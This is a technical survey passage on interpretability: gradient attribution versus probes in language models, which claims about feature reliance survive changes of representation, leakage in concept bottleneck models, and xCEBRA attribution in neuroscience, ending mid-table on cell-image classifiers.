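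In their experiments, Guo and colleagues grouped prompts by task, answer and length. Their evaluation groups had at most 11 prompts, so the differences within a group span at most ten dimensions of a space with thousands. About 99.9% of a typical steering edit lay outside that span, partly because the groups were small. More varied prompts would span more directions. The theorem also assumes that c could be any of a very broad class of functions. When the network's internals are accessible, c is known, and a single backward pass per prompt computes the missing gradients.

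### Why a probe and an edit can disagree

A probe predicts an edit's effect by multiplying the slope of the output against the feature by the average edit. Guo and colleagues prove that the difference between this prediction and the attribution consists of exactly three terms, and each of their examples isolates one term. The last column of the table adds the effect of the full edit.

| Activations | Function | Edit | Probe's prediction | Attribution | Full effect |
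|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally often | z³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| (u, u) | z₂ | Add 1 to z₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 or 2, equally often | z²/4 | Set z to 0 | −½ | −1 | −½ |

With z³, the probe fits a line through two distant points and misses the steeper local slope. With the copied features, it assigns z₁ an effect that comes entirely from z₂. In the last example, the edit is largest where the function is most sensitive, and multiplying the average edit by a single slope doesn't account for this. The full effect still equals the probe's prediction, but the attribution is twice that. Attribution is exact for very small edits but can be badly wrong for large ones.

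### Gradients and probes in four language models

Guo and colleagues tested how much this matters in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with an SAE at one layer. Their eleven tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms and doing arithmetic. They used 7,063 prompts to select features, mostly with a version of DFI, and another 1,755 for evaluation.

For each selected feature, a fitted linear probe predicted the log-probability of the correct answer from the activations at the last position in the prompt. The table compares the attribution for steering with the probe's slope, then shows how well gradients and probes predicted the effects of removing single features. The errors are in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability within each task.

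| Model | Median size of attribution relative to probe's slope | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Mean error, gradient | Mean error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The probes' sign scores of 17% to 35% count a prediction of zero as wrong, which can put a score below chance. A probe that reads only the last position predicts zero whenever the feature is inactive there, even if removing the feature changes earlier positions. Guo and colleagues therefore also tried probes that average over all positions. These rarely predicted zero, but for the two Gemma models their sign still differed from the attribution's in about half of cases.

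The gradients predicted the direction of an effect better than its size. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was about 0.6 for the Gemma models, compared with 0.94 for GPT-2 and 0.97 for Llama.

In a separate steering test, attribution matched the effects of very small steps almost perfectly. This mainly confirms that the gradients were correct, since a derivative has to predict small changes. Attribution still had the correct sign in at least 93% of cases when the step was as large as the feature's highest observed activity, which is more informative. At five times that size, its prediction was off by more than half for most of the features selected with DFI.

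Guo and colleagues also used attribution to choose sets of up to ten features to remove. On new prompts, removing these sets had larger effects than removing sets chosen by correlation or by a probe's slope in all 28 combinations of model and task. The effects were also larger than those of sets chosen by DFI in 23 of the 28, but the average difference from DFI was uncertain enough that it could be zero.

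A feature's association with a prediction can differ greatly from its effect on that prediction. For example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. DFI selected 39 features for this task. Removing the top-ranked feature raised the probability only to 0.353, while removing the 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this edit was only a quarter as large. In standardised units, the gradients predicted a change of 0.012 for the first removal and 0.224 for the second, and the actual changes were 0.015 and 0.201.

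Guo and colleagues chose this example afterwards, using a rule that required attribution to outperform DFI on the task, so it illustrates the difference but doesn't show how common it is. The 23rd feature had been lowering the probability of the correct answer. DFI would not have revealed this even if it had ranked the feature first, because it measures the amount of predictive signal, not its direction.

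## Which claims about reliance survive a change of representation

Suppose a model for reading scans has two features, lesion size (z₁) and scanner brightness (z₂), and predicts a risk score of 2z₁. A hospital retrains the model, and the new encoder outputs z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. The new head gives both features a weight of 1, so the score is still 2z₁ for every scan. An analyst who reads the weights of both heads will report that the original model's score relies on one feature and the retrained model's score relies equally on two.

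Another retraining might produce the features −3z₂ and 0.5z₁, with weights 0 and 4. The table compares the three models on a scan with lesion size 3 and brightness 1.

| Model | Features | Values for this scan | Head weights | Score | Effect of setting feature 1 to 0 | Effect of setting feature 2 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (z₁, z₂) | (3, 1) | (2, 0) | 6 | −6 | 0 |
| B | (z₁ + z₂, z₁ − z₂) | (4, 2) | (1, 1) | 6 | −4 | −2 |
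| C | (−3z₂, 0.5z₁) | (−3, 1.5) | (0, 4) | 6 | 0 | −6 |

Models A and C support the same report once the analyst has matched their features. In both models, the lesion feature alone accounts for the whole score. Its weight is 4 in C and 2 in A only because the feature has different units in the two models.

In B, the effects of removing features depend on the scanner, although the score doesn't. For a scan with the same lesion but a brightness of −1, the effects −4 and −2 swap while the score stays at 6. This happens because removing one feature changes both underlying quantities. In the original scan, setting z₁ + z₂ to 0 while keeping z₁ − z₂ at 2 changes the lesion size to 1 and the brightness to −1.

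B could also mislead someone who labels features by what they correlate with. The brightness in one of its features cancels the brightness in the other, so brightness doesn't affect the score. But if lesion size and brightness are independent and have equal variance, each feature has a correlation of 0.71 with brightness, ignoring the sign. Each also has a non-zero weight, so that person could wrongly conclude that the scanner affects the score.

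### How the head changes with the features

Let the first model's score be w · z, and let the second model's features be z′ = Az for an invertible matrix A. The scores are equal for every z if

w′ · Az = w · z, and therefore Aᵀw′ = w, or w′ = A⁻ᵀw,

where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of the transpose of A. For model B, Aᵀw′ = w means that w′₁ + w′₂ = 2 and w′₁ − w′₂ = 0, so both weights are 1. (The rule gives the only possible head if the features vary in every direction, which copied features, for example, don't.) Marconato and colleagues state the same rule for language models that meet the diversity condition, with differences between answer vectors in place of w.

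With a nonlinear head, the rule applies to the gradients instead of the weights. The neuroscience method xCEBRA computes attributions of a feature to the raw inputs, and these attributions change with A itself.

An invertible matrix can turn any non-zero weight vector into any other. So if the evidence allows all invertible matrices, feature 1 could have a large weight, a negative weight or zero weight. If the evidence allows only rotations and reflections, it fixes the length of the weight vector but not its direction.

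An edit to one model's features has the same effect in the other model if the analyst translates it into that model's features. Enlarging the lesion by one unit adds (1, 0) to A's features and (1, 1) to B's, and both scores rise by 2. In general, adding v in the first model corresponds to adding Av in the second, and the effects w · v and w′ · Av are equal. Without this translation, "add 1 to feature 1" describes a different edit in each model.

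### What weight decay and sparsity change

Models A, B and C make the same predictions, but the squared weights of their heads sum to 4, 2 and 16. Weight decay on the head alone, which penalises this sum, would favour B, the model that mixes lesion and scanner, only because B's features are larger. If lesion size and brightness are independent and every model's features have variance one, the sum is the same for all three.

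A penalty on the absolute size of the weights distinguishes the rescaled models. If z₁ and z₂ have variance one, the penalty is 2 for A and 2.83 for B, so minimising it selects the unmixed features. But if the true score were z₁ + z₂, minimising it would select the mixed ones.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyses the effect of penalising all the weights in a linear network with two weight matrices, where the second matrix can undo any invertible linear change to the hidden features. The solutions with the smallest total squared weights differ only by rotations and reflections of those features. Weight decay can therefore stop equivalent models from differing by a stretch of the hidden features, but a rotation can still mix lesion size with brightness.

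Without such a penalty, a network can solve the same task with very different hidden features. Braun and colleagues chose weights that arranged the hidden features of the training items in the shape of an elephant, while the network still solved its task. They also edited a ReLU network trained on handwritten digits so that its activations for 1,024 images resembled a picture of two elephants. Every training image kept its predicted class, though this is a weaker condition than keeping the exact outputs.

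Braun and colleagues proved that, for linear networks, neither low error on new data nor robustness to input noise rules out arbitrary hidden features. Robustness to weight noise does rule them out, up to rotations and reflections. They constructed the elephant examples deliberately, so the examples don't show what ordinary training produces.

### Which claims survive which transformations

The next table lists claims an analyst might make about a model. "Yes" means the claim carries over to every model whose features differ by a transformation of the given kind, after the analyst has matched the features and adjusted the head to keep the predictions the same. All the transformations are smooth.

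| Claim | Any invertible map | Linear | Rigid | Block-diagonal | Permutation with a function per feature | Permutation with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A given change to the raw input changes the prediction by a given amount | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A linear probe decodes a property with a given accuracy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A linear head uses a given subspace | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
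| Two inputs are a given straight-line distance apart | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Two inputs are a given distance apart, measured through a decoder | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The prediction relies on a given group of features | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The prediction relies on a given single feature | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| One standard deviation of a feature changes the prediction by a given amount | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
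| Raising a feature raises the prediction | No | No | No | No | No | No |

A change of representation preserves linear decoding accuracy only if the probe is refitted. Braun and colleagues fitted a linear decoder to one network's hidden features, then applied it to a succession of other networks that compute the same function. The decoder's error rose rapidly.

The last row is "No" throughout because even permutation with scaling can flip a feature's sign. The claim that larger lesions raise the score still survives, because flipping the sign reverses both the feature's relation to lesion size and its effect on the score, and the two reversals cancel.

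Xi and Bloem-Reddy describe a related problem in which two laboratories have equivalent models. If both choose the same feature values and decode them, they generally get different results, because the numbers have no meaning outside each model. The laboratories can avoid this by using data examples to specify the values. "Give feature 1 the value it has for scan 17" is the same edit in both laboratories whenever the features match one-to-one, even if each feature has been transformed by its own nonlinear function, whereas "set feature 1 to 0.7" may not be.

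The effect of setting a feature to zero can also change between equivalent models if their features can differ by an added constant, as many identifiability theorems allow. Suppose a model's lesion feature is 0.5z₁ + 10, and its head multiplies this feature by 4 and subtracts 40, so the score is still 2z₁. For the example scan, setting the feature to zero lowers the score by 46 instead of 6. Setting it to its average over all scans would have the same effect in both models.

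### Distances that equivalent models share

Only rigid maps preserve straight-line distances between features. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) proved in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models* that another kind of distance is identifiable even when the features are not. The result applies to generative models, which have a decoder that turns features into data.

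The idea is to measure the path between two points after decoding it. A small step dz in the features has the length

‖J(z) dz‖,

where J(z) is the matrix of the decoder's derivatives at z. The distance between two points is the length of the shortest path between them. If an equivalent model has features z′ = T(z), its decoder produces the same data from z′ as the first does from z. By the chain rule, J(z) dz = J′(z′) dz′, so every path has the same length in both models.

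For example, suppose the data are positions in centimetres. One model's feature is the position, and the other's is its cube. Points at 1, 2 and 3 cm are equally spaced in the first model, but in the second the gaps are 7 and 19. After decoding, neighbouring points are 1 cm apart in both models.

Angles and volumes are identifiable by the same argument. The argument requires smooth decoders that map different feature vectors to different outputs, have full-rank derivatives and share the same range of outputs. Syrota and colleagues also proved that straight-line distances are identifiable only if the surface of possible outputs has no curvature.

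They trained 30 models from different random seeds on each of two image data sets and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in every model. On handwritten digits, they used a decoder that met their assumptions. On photographs of faces, they used an ordinary VAE, whose decoder might map different features to the same output. In both cases, the decoded distances varied less between runs, relative to their averages, than the straight-line distances did.

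The significance test is backwards because it uses the hoped-for result as the null hypothesis. Its t-statistics of −8.6 and −22.3 would still strongly reject the opposite hypothesis. But the 100 pairs come from the same models, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

These distances depend on how the analyst compares the data. If tissue scans are compared pixel by pixel, a darker stain could count as a large difference because it changes almost every pixel. The distances also don't divide the representation into separate features, so they can support the claim that a model places two scans close together, but not that a diagnosis relies on feature 3.

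### The argument for requiring identifiability

The case for requiring identifiability can now be set out in premises:

1. Evidence supports a claim about reliance only if the claim holds in every model that fits the evidence equally well.
2. The representations of those models differ by the transformations in H.
3. If H contains all invertible linear maps, a claim about a single feature can hold in one of the models and fail in another.
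4. Evidence therefore supports claims about single features only if H is smaller, usually limited to permutation and scaling.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defends a version of the first premise. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that appeared to predict the emotional content of the photographs, because the analysis did not correct for the number of tests.

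Analyses of neural networks can fail in a similar way. In one of the paper's experiments, linear probes decoded the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of the language model BERT with better than chance accuracy. But the probes did not do significantly better on any layer than they did on 100 copies of the network with random weights.

The paper defines an interpretability task by the questions asked about a network, the explanations allowed, and the measure of error. The task is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore. Otherwise the researcher should report the whole set of equally good explanations instead of picking one.

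Suppose a small model copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two internal components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either component is 1. We explain the output by naming the components that matter and setting the others to 0. Naming A alone, B alone, or both reproduces the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest explanation rules out naming both, but it doesn't decide between A and B.

Experiments on the components distinguish between the tied explanations. If X is 0 and an investigator sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, whereas the explanation that names only B predicts 0. A similar experiment on B rules out the explanation that names only A. Adding questions can rule out perfect explanations but never add new ones, so removing questions cannot make a task identifiable.

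### How far the premises hold

The first premise resembles Sevetlidis's fiber criterion, applied to claims about reliance. Taken literally, the premise is too strict. If 95 of 100 retrained networks relied mostly on a lesion feature, this would be good evidence for the claim, even if no theorem excluded the other five. A more reasonable version requires agreement among the models that training is likely to produce. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* allows for this by suggesting that researchers assign probabilities to the competing explanations.

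The second premise is the definition of H, so the question is how large H is for a particular model. For many common models, the theorem of Roeder and colleagues limits H to linear maps, but only if the predictions are identical. Nearly identical predictions allow a wider range of maps, which makes claims about single features even less secure.

H can also be smaller than the theorem suggests. For example, ReLU features cannot be negative, so an encoder that ends in a ReLU could not output z₁ − z₂ for a scan with z₂ greater than z₁. If the features of both models take every combination of non-negative values, a linear map between them can only reorder and rescale them. In real data, many combinations may never occur, and the map could then mix features.

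Models A and B establish the third premise, which also holds when two models share a feature exactly. Suppose that the score is z₁ + z₂, and that one model has features (z₁, z₂) while the other has (z₁, z₁ + z₂). The first model's head has weights (1, 1) and the second's has weights (0, 1). Removing z₁ while holding the other feature fixed changes the score in the first model but not in the second, where the other feature already includes z₁. Whether a prediction relies on a feature therefore depends on which other features are held fixed, so identifying the feature alone is not enough to support the claim.

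The conclusion requires slightly more than some claims need. Identifying features up to permutation and a separate function per feature is enough to say that a prediction relies on a feature at all. To say that it relies on tissue rather than scanner features, only the groups need to be identified.

### Explaining only one network

An engineer may only want to explain one particular network. The evidence then includes that network's weights, so no other model fits the evidence, and the first premise is no obstacle. "Setting feature 1 to zero lowers this score by 4" is true of model B, and anyone with access to B can check it.

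Such a statement applies only to B, and even there it is little evidence of whether the scanner matters. Both features contain brightness and affect the score, yet brightness itself has no effect on the score. The engineer would do better to scan the same tissue at two brightness settings, because a change to the raw input has the same effect in every equivalent model. This test requires a second scan or a realistic simulation, and it shows whether the scanner matters but not how the network handles it.

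Even when we know the whole network, several explanations of it can be equally good, as they were in the example with components A and B until the investigator intervened on the network's parts.

### Retreating to subspaces

Another response is to make claims about subspaces instead of single features, because those claims survive any invertible linear map. Marconato and colleagues explain why some of them are secure. If the difference between the answer vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference for "lucky" and "luckiest", within the directions that affect predictions, then the logarithm of one pair's probability ratio is always a fixed multiple of the other's. The converse also holds, so all models with the same predictions share this parallel relationship.

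For a single prediction, however, a linear head uses a one-dimensional subspace, and the position along it is the prediction itself, up to a constant. The claim that the prediction relies on that subspace is true in every equivalent model but explains almost nothing. To be informative, the claim has to connect the subspace to something else, such as brightness.

Amnesic probing could test the connection by removing the direction from which a probe reads brightness, but its result can change under a linear map of the features. In model A, the direction is (0, 1), and removing it leaves the score of 2z₁ unchanged. If the features are instead (z₁, z₁ + z₂), with head weights (2, 0), the score is still 2z₁, but the probe computes brightness as the second feature minus the first, so its direction is (−1, 1). Removing the component along that direction turns both features into z₁ + z₂/2, and the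 score becomes 2z₁ + z₂. For the example scan, the score rises from 6 to 7, as if the model had relied on brightness.

Removing a direction can have different effects in two linearly related sets of features, because removal usually keeps everything at right angles to that direction, and linear maps don't generally preserve right angles. Whitening both sets first would solve this, because whitened features that match linearly can differ only by a rotation or reflection. Analysts who report the effect of removing a subspace should therefore also report what the removal left unchanged.

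### Labelling the features

If the problem is that nobody specified the features, one option is a concept bottleneck model, in which people specify them in advance. Its encoder learns to predict labelled concepts, such as tumour grade, and its head uses those predicted concepts to make the final prediction. A doctor can inspect the predicted concepts and correct any that are wrong.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2026) examines why labels may not be enough. The features can leak, meaning they carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. Suppose that when a lesion is large, an encoder gives the concept "large lesion" a probability of 0.9 on bright scans and 0.6 on dim ones. Both values count as a correct "yes", so the concept's accuracy on these scans is perfect, but the head can also infer the scan's brightness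 from the difference.

In one example, a model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which the biopsy concepts don't cover. The model may store clues about spread in its value for tumour grade, in which case a doctor who corrects the grade also changes those clues.

Parisini and colleagues measure how much a learned concept ĉᵢ reveals about the answer y beyond what the true concept cᵢ reveals:

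max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)),

where I is mutual information and H(y) is here the entropy of the answer. A second score measures extra information shared between concepts. Across eight data sets and variants, the first score's correlation with a model's loss of accuracy when given the true concepts ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

Accuracy scores can miss leakage completely. The next table compares pairs of models that Parisini and colleagues chose for their similar accuracy. The last column gives the accuracy of a head trained on the true concepts minus the accuracy of the model's own head when given the true concepts.

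| Data set | Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Accuracy lost with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | Concepts as probabilities | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.0 points |
| TabularToy | Concepts as unbounded scores | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 points |
| dSprites | Stronger training on concepts | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.0 points |
| dSprites | Weaker training on concepts | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 points |
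| Shapes3D | Stronger training on concepts | 100% | 100% | 0.0 points |
| Shapes3D | Weaker training on concepts | 100% | 100% | 67.4 points |

The two Shapes3D models both look perfect, but replacing one model's concept values with the correct ones cuts its accuracy by two thirds. Its head evidently relies on something other than the concepts. The labels had narrowed H only to changes that keep each value on the correct side of the threshold, so the values can still carry a lot of other information.

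Rounding every concept to yes or no and training the head separately prevents leakage by design, but accuracy can fall sharply when the list of concepts is incomplete. After Parisini and colleagues removed a significant fraction of the concepts from five data sets, heads trained on the true values of the rest reached 66% to 84% accuracy, compared with almost 100% before. Models that used probabilities instead of yes-or-no values leaked more with the shorter lists in 14 of 15 comparisons. They also leaked more in 7 of 9 comparisons when the head was linear but the task was not.

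*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because concept lists are normally incomplete. On this view, leakage is benign if a model stays accurate and still improves when people correct its concepts. The paper proposes encouraging benign leakage by also training the model to predict well when all its concepts have their true values.

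*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can come arbitrarily close to meeting the proposed conditions for benign leakage and still do arbitrarily worse after a correction. The proposed training reduced the harm from correcting all the concepts but didn't reliably prevent harm from correcting only some, as a busy doctor would.

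Correcting only some of a model's concept predictions can make its answer worse if their errors had cancelled out. Suppose the answer is the sum of two concepts with true values 1 and 0, and the model predicts 0 and 1. Its answer of 1 is correct. Correcting only the first concept changes the answer to 2, and correcting both restores it to 1. Verghese and colleagues substantially reduced this harm by adding a penalty whenever a further correction increases the error.

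Espinosa Zarlenga's defence is reasonable if the goal is an accurate model that people can correct. But it doesn't show that a prediction relies only on the named concept, because benign leakage is still information beyond that concept.

### Identified features still lack names and a unique head

Identifiability up to permutation and scaling would rule out model B and leave models such as A and C. It would not establish that C's second feature is lesion size. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues treat naming a feature as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. If a description predicts when a feature is active, that is evidence of an association but doesn't confirm the feature's causal role.

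Nor do identified features determine the head. Strongly correlated features are one reason, since many heads can then fit equally well. Missing combinations of features are another. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) uses the task of deciding whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd, with training pairs that never combine an even first digit with an odd second one. Let a and b be 1 for an odd digit and 0 for an even one, and suppose the encoder recovers both perfectly. Two possible heads are |a − b| and a − b:

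| First digit | Second digit | Head \|a − b\| | Head a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | 0 | 0 |
| Odd | Odd | 0 | 0 |
| Odd | Even | 1 | 1 |
| Even | Odd (never in training) | 1 | −1 |

Both heads fit all the training data. If the first digit is even, changing the second from even to odd raises one head's output by 1 and lowers the other's by 1. Both heads use the same named features, but the training data don't determine the direction of the second feature's effect.

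*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions under which both the concepts and the head are identifiable. In its experiments, existing methods often failed to meet these conditions, even with several remedies combined. For a deployed model, an analyst can inspect the head directly instead of having to identify it from data. But a claim about how the features relate to the answer in general needs data that include the missing combinations.

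## Attribution with identified features in neuroscience and cell biology

Neuroscientists can often measure some of the factors behind their data. For example, a camera can track a rat's position while electrodes record its neurons. Researchers can then use the position as an auxiliary variable and ask which neurons respond to it. The method xCEBRA builds on CEBRA, a contrastive method for learning features from neural recordings, and includes a theorem about this kind of attribution.

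### CEBRA

In *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioral and neural analysis*, Schneider, Lee and Mathis (2022) trained an encoder that turns the activity of many neurons at one moment into a few features. They used a version of the InfoNCE loss in which a positive pair is two moments of a recording instead of two views of one image. The user can pair moments by behaviour (such as similar positions), by closeness in time, or by both.

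CEBRA's developers tested it on recordings from the hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, while rats ran along a 1.6-metre track. A simple decoder located the rat from CEBRA's features with a median error of 5.8 cm. When the developers trained the encoder on shuffled positions, the error rose to 44.7 cm. The features also agreed better between rats than those of a VAE that used the same behavioural labels. Some of this agreement is built in, because training on position makes every rat's features reflect the same track. A more informative result is that the features had a similar arrangement when training paired moments by time alone, without position labels. Researchers have since used the time-based version on human brain scans, for example in *Psychedelics align brain activity with context*.

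### What xCEBRA tries to recover

CEBRA's features don't show which neurons respond to which factor. Schneider, González Laiz and colleagues (2025), in *Time-series attribution maps with regularized contrastive learning*, developed xCEBRA to find out. They assume that the factors u come in groups, such as the animal's position and everything else that affects the neurons. An attribution map is a matrix A with a row for each neuron and a column for each factor. The true map has its zeros in the same places as the matrix of derivatives of the mixing function g,

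J_g(u)ᵢⱼ = ∂xᵢ/∂uⱼ,

where xᵢ is the activity of neuron i. A zero means that factor j has no effect on neuron i. The definition of identifiability for such maps uses two equivalences:

- Two encoders h′ and h* are equivalent up to blocks if h′(x) = B h*(x), where B is an invertible block-diagonal matrix with one block per group.
- Two maps A′ and A* have the same connectivity if A′ᵢⱼ is non-zero exactly when A*ᵢⱼ is.

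An attribution method is identifiable if encoders that are equivalent up to blocks always give attribution maps with the same connectivity. The non-zero entries can differ in size and sign, so the definition covers, for example, whether a neuron responds to position but not how strongly.

### Training and inversion

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Divide the features into groups, for example four for position and ten for unmeasured factors.
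2. Train all the groups with a contrastive loss. For position, pick a random moment and a random change in position that occurred somewhere in the recording, then pair the moment with the one whose position best matches that change. For unmeasured factors, pair neighbouring moments.
3. Add the penalty λ‖J_h(x)‖², where J_h(x) holds the derivatives of the features with respect to the neurons and the penalty sums their squares. Raise λ as far as possible without increasing the contrastive loss.
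4. Compute the pseudo-inverse J_h⁺(x), which generalises the inverse to matrices that aren't square. Add up its absolute values over all moments, and count entries above a threshold as connections.

Before adding the penalty, the user can check whether the measured variable is related to the factors. If it isn't, the lowest possible contrastive loss is log N, where N is the number of negative examples, and the features collapse to a single point. A loss clearly below log N therefore shows some relationship, although it could come from another quantity correlated with the measured one.

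A small example shows why the last step inverts the derivatives. Suppose x₁ = u₁ and x₂ = u₁ + u₂. An encoder can recover the factors exactly with z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = x₂ − x₁.

| Quantity | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of u₁ on the neuron | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of u₂ on the neuron | 0 | 1 |
| Derivative of z₁ with respect to the neuron | 1 | 0 |
| Derivative of z₂ with respect to the neuron | −1 | 1 |

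The encoder uses neuron 1 to recover u₂, because it must subtract u₁ from the activity of neuron 2, but u₂ has no effect on neuron 1. Inverting the encoder's derivatives gives the true effects in the first two rows.

The penalty matters when several neurons carry the same information. If x₁ and x₂ both equal a single factor u, any encoder of the form a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂ recovers u. With a = 1, the pseudo-inverse is (1, 0), so neuron 2 seems unconnected to u. The penalty is smallest at a = ½, which gives the correct answer, (1, 1). This resembles the earlier problem of a head that uses two copies of one feature. Here the penalty helps because the goal is to find which neurons respond to u, not which ones a particular encoder uses.

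### The theorem and its limits

The theorem assumes that:

- the mixing function is injective and adds no noise;
- each group of factors changes over time independently of the others, in a way that matches the similarity measure in the loss;
- each measured variable determines the factors in its group, and the reverse;
- there is unlimited data, and training reaches the minimum of the penalised loss.

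Under these conditions, contrastive training gives h(g(u)) = Bu, where B is a block-diagonal matrix. Taking derivatives of both sides gives

J_h(x) J_g(u) = B.

Many encoders satisfy this equation when there are more neurons than factors. The one with the smallest penalty also satisfies

J_h⁺(x) = J_g(u) B⁻¹.

B⁻¹ mixes columns only within a group, so a neuron that responds to no factor in a group still has only zeros there.

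Schneider and colleagues conclude that the method identifies every zero entry, which is too strong if a group contains several factors. Suppose a neuron responds to a rat's east–west position but not its north–south position. Its derivatives with respect to these two factors are (1, 0), but rotating the position features by 45 degrees makes both entries non-zero. We can therefore use the theorem to determine whether a neuron responds to position, but not to which coordinate, which is the usual limit of identifiability up to blocks.

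The definition of the true map also requires the zeros to be in the same places for all values of the factors. A place cell doesn't meet this requirement, because it fires only when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings and its activity barely changes elsewhere. Combining many moments helps in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover this case.

### Comparison with other attribution methods

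Schneider and colleagues first tested xCEBRA on simulated recordings of 100,000 time points, generated from four to nine factors in two groups. One group affected all the simulated neurons and the other affected only some. They compared xCEBRA's inverted gradients with several common methods, including feature ablation, Shapley values and integrated gradients. Feature ablation removes an input and records how the output changes. Shapley values average an input's contribution over many combinations of the other inputs, and integrated gradients add up gradients along a path from a reference input.

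The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a real connection scores higher than an absent one. Random scoring would give 50%. The supervised encoder learned to predict only the measured variable. The first three result columns are for the measured factors, and the last is for unmeasured ones.

| Attribution method | Supervised encoder, with penalty | xCEBRA encoder, no penalty | xCEBRA encoder, with penalty | Unmeasured factors, with penalty |
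|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 88.5% | 82.9% | 85.2% | 86.7% |
| Shapley values, shuffled inputs | 89.2% | 81.6% | 85.1% | 87.5% |
| Shapley values, inputs set to zero | 84.9% | 81.6% | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 84.9% | 83.9% | 86.9% | 86.8% |
| Plain gradient | 93.0% | 79.2% | 88.0% | 91.9% |
| Inverted gradient | 92.9% | 87.9% | 98.2% | 99.2% |

The full combination did best, as the theorem predicts. Inverting the gradient didn't help with the supervised encoder, probably because that encoder doesn't represent the unmeasured factors. In the two-neuron example, an encoder that outputs only x₂ − x₁ has the pseudo-inverse (−½, ½), which wrongly connects u₂ to neuron 1. The inversion works only if the encoder also recovers u₁.

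The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods, which describe the inputs a network uses. An encoder that recovers u₂ depends on neuron 1, so a high Shapley value for that neuron would correctly describe the encoder. The scoring counts it as an error because the true map describes how the data were generated. xCEBRA is better at finding the neurons that a factor affects, but not necessarily at explaining what a network relies on.

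In practice, nobody knows how many factors there are. Schneider and colleagues suggest increasing the number of features until the agreement between training runs peaks. On data with six factors, agreement after the best affine alignment rose from 80–85% with two features to almost 100% with five or six, then fell. This method was less exact for choosing the sizes of two groups at once. Agreement was highest with groups of two or three features and at most five in total, although each true group had three. Runs that agreed more also tended to have more accurate attribution maps, so agreement was a useful guide to accuracy, which experimenters can't observe.

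### Simulated and recorded neurons

A more realistic simulation had 400 neurons, split equally among place cells, grid cells, head direction cells and speed cells. Grid cells fire at locations that form a regular hexagonal pattern. Only the place and grid cells depended on position, and xCEBRA separated them from the rest with an AUROC of 99.9%. The simulated animal's position depended on its earlier velocity, so the groups of factors weren't fully independent, and the method evidently worked anyway. But the test was too easy to distinguish the best methods, since adding the penalty to an ordinary supervised encoder raised the AUROC of its plain gradients from 64% to 100%.

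Schneider and colleagues then applied xCEBRA to recordings of 128 grid cells from rats. They compared each neuron's attribution to position with its grid score, a standard measure of how hexagonal its firing pattern is, and report that the comparison separated the cell types. The true map for these neurons is unknown, and the grid score, like the attribution, comes from activity and position. The result therefore shows that two measures of the same relationship broadly agree, which is much weaker evidence than the artificial data provide.

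Even a perfect map would only link factors to recorded neurons. It wouldn't show how a prediction depends on those factors, because it doesn't include a prediction head. Suppose a device uses the features to predict where a rat will turn. xCEBRA could show which neurons respond to position, but finding out whether the predicted turn relies on position would still require examining the device's weights or changing the features it uses.

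### Cell images from new plates

Nelson and colleagues instead studied the step from features to a prediction. Biologists often alter a gene in cells, then stain and photograph the cells to see what changed. The images also vary between microscopes, laboratories and plates (the trays that hold the samples). A classifier that recognises altered cells by these technical differences may fail on a new plate.

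Classifiers made of many decision trees were trained to distinguish altered cells from 22,062 unaltered controls, using features from OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder for cell images. They were trained on 80% of the plates and tested on the remaining 20%. The features were used in four versions: unchanged, whitened, whitened and then rotated by ICA, and whitened and then rotated at random. The table gives the AUROC for each altered gene, which is the probability that an altered sample scores higher than a control.

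| Gene | Number of experiments | Unchanged | Whitened | Whitened, ICA | Whitened, random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CYP11B1 | 1 | 0.663 | 0.692 | 0.709 | 0.678 |
| EIF3H | 1 | 0.682 | 0.724 | 0.749 | 0.725 |
| HCK | 1 | 0.670 | 0.693 | 0.711 | 0.668 |
| MTOR | 6 | 0.663 | 0.690 | 0.705 | 0.679 |
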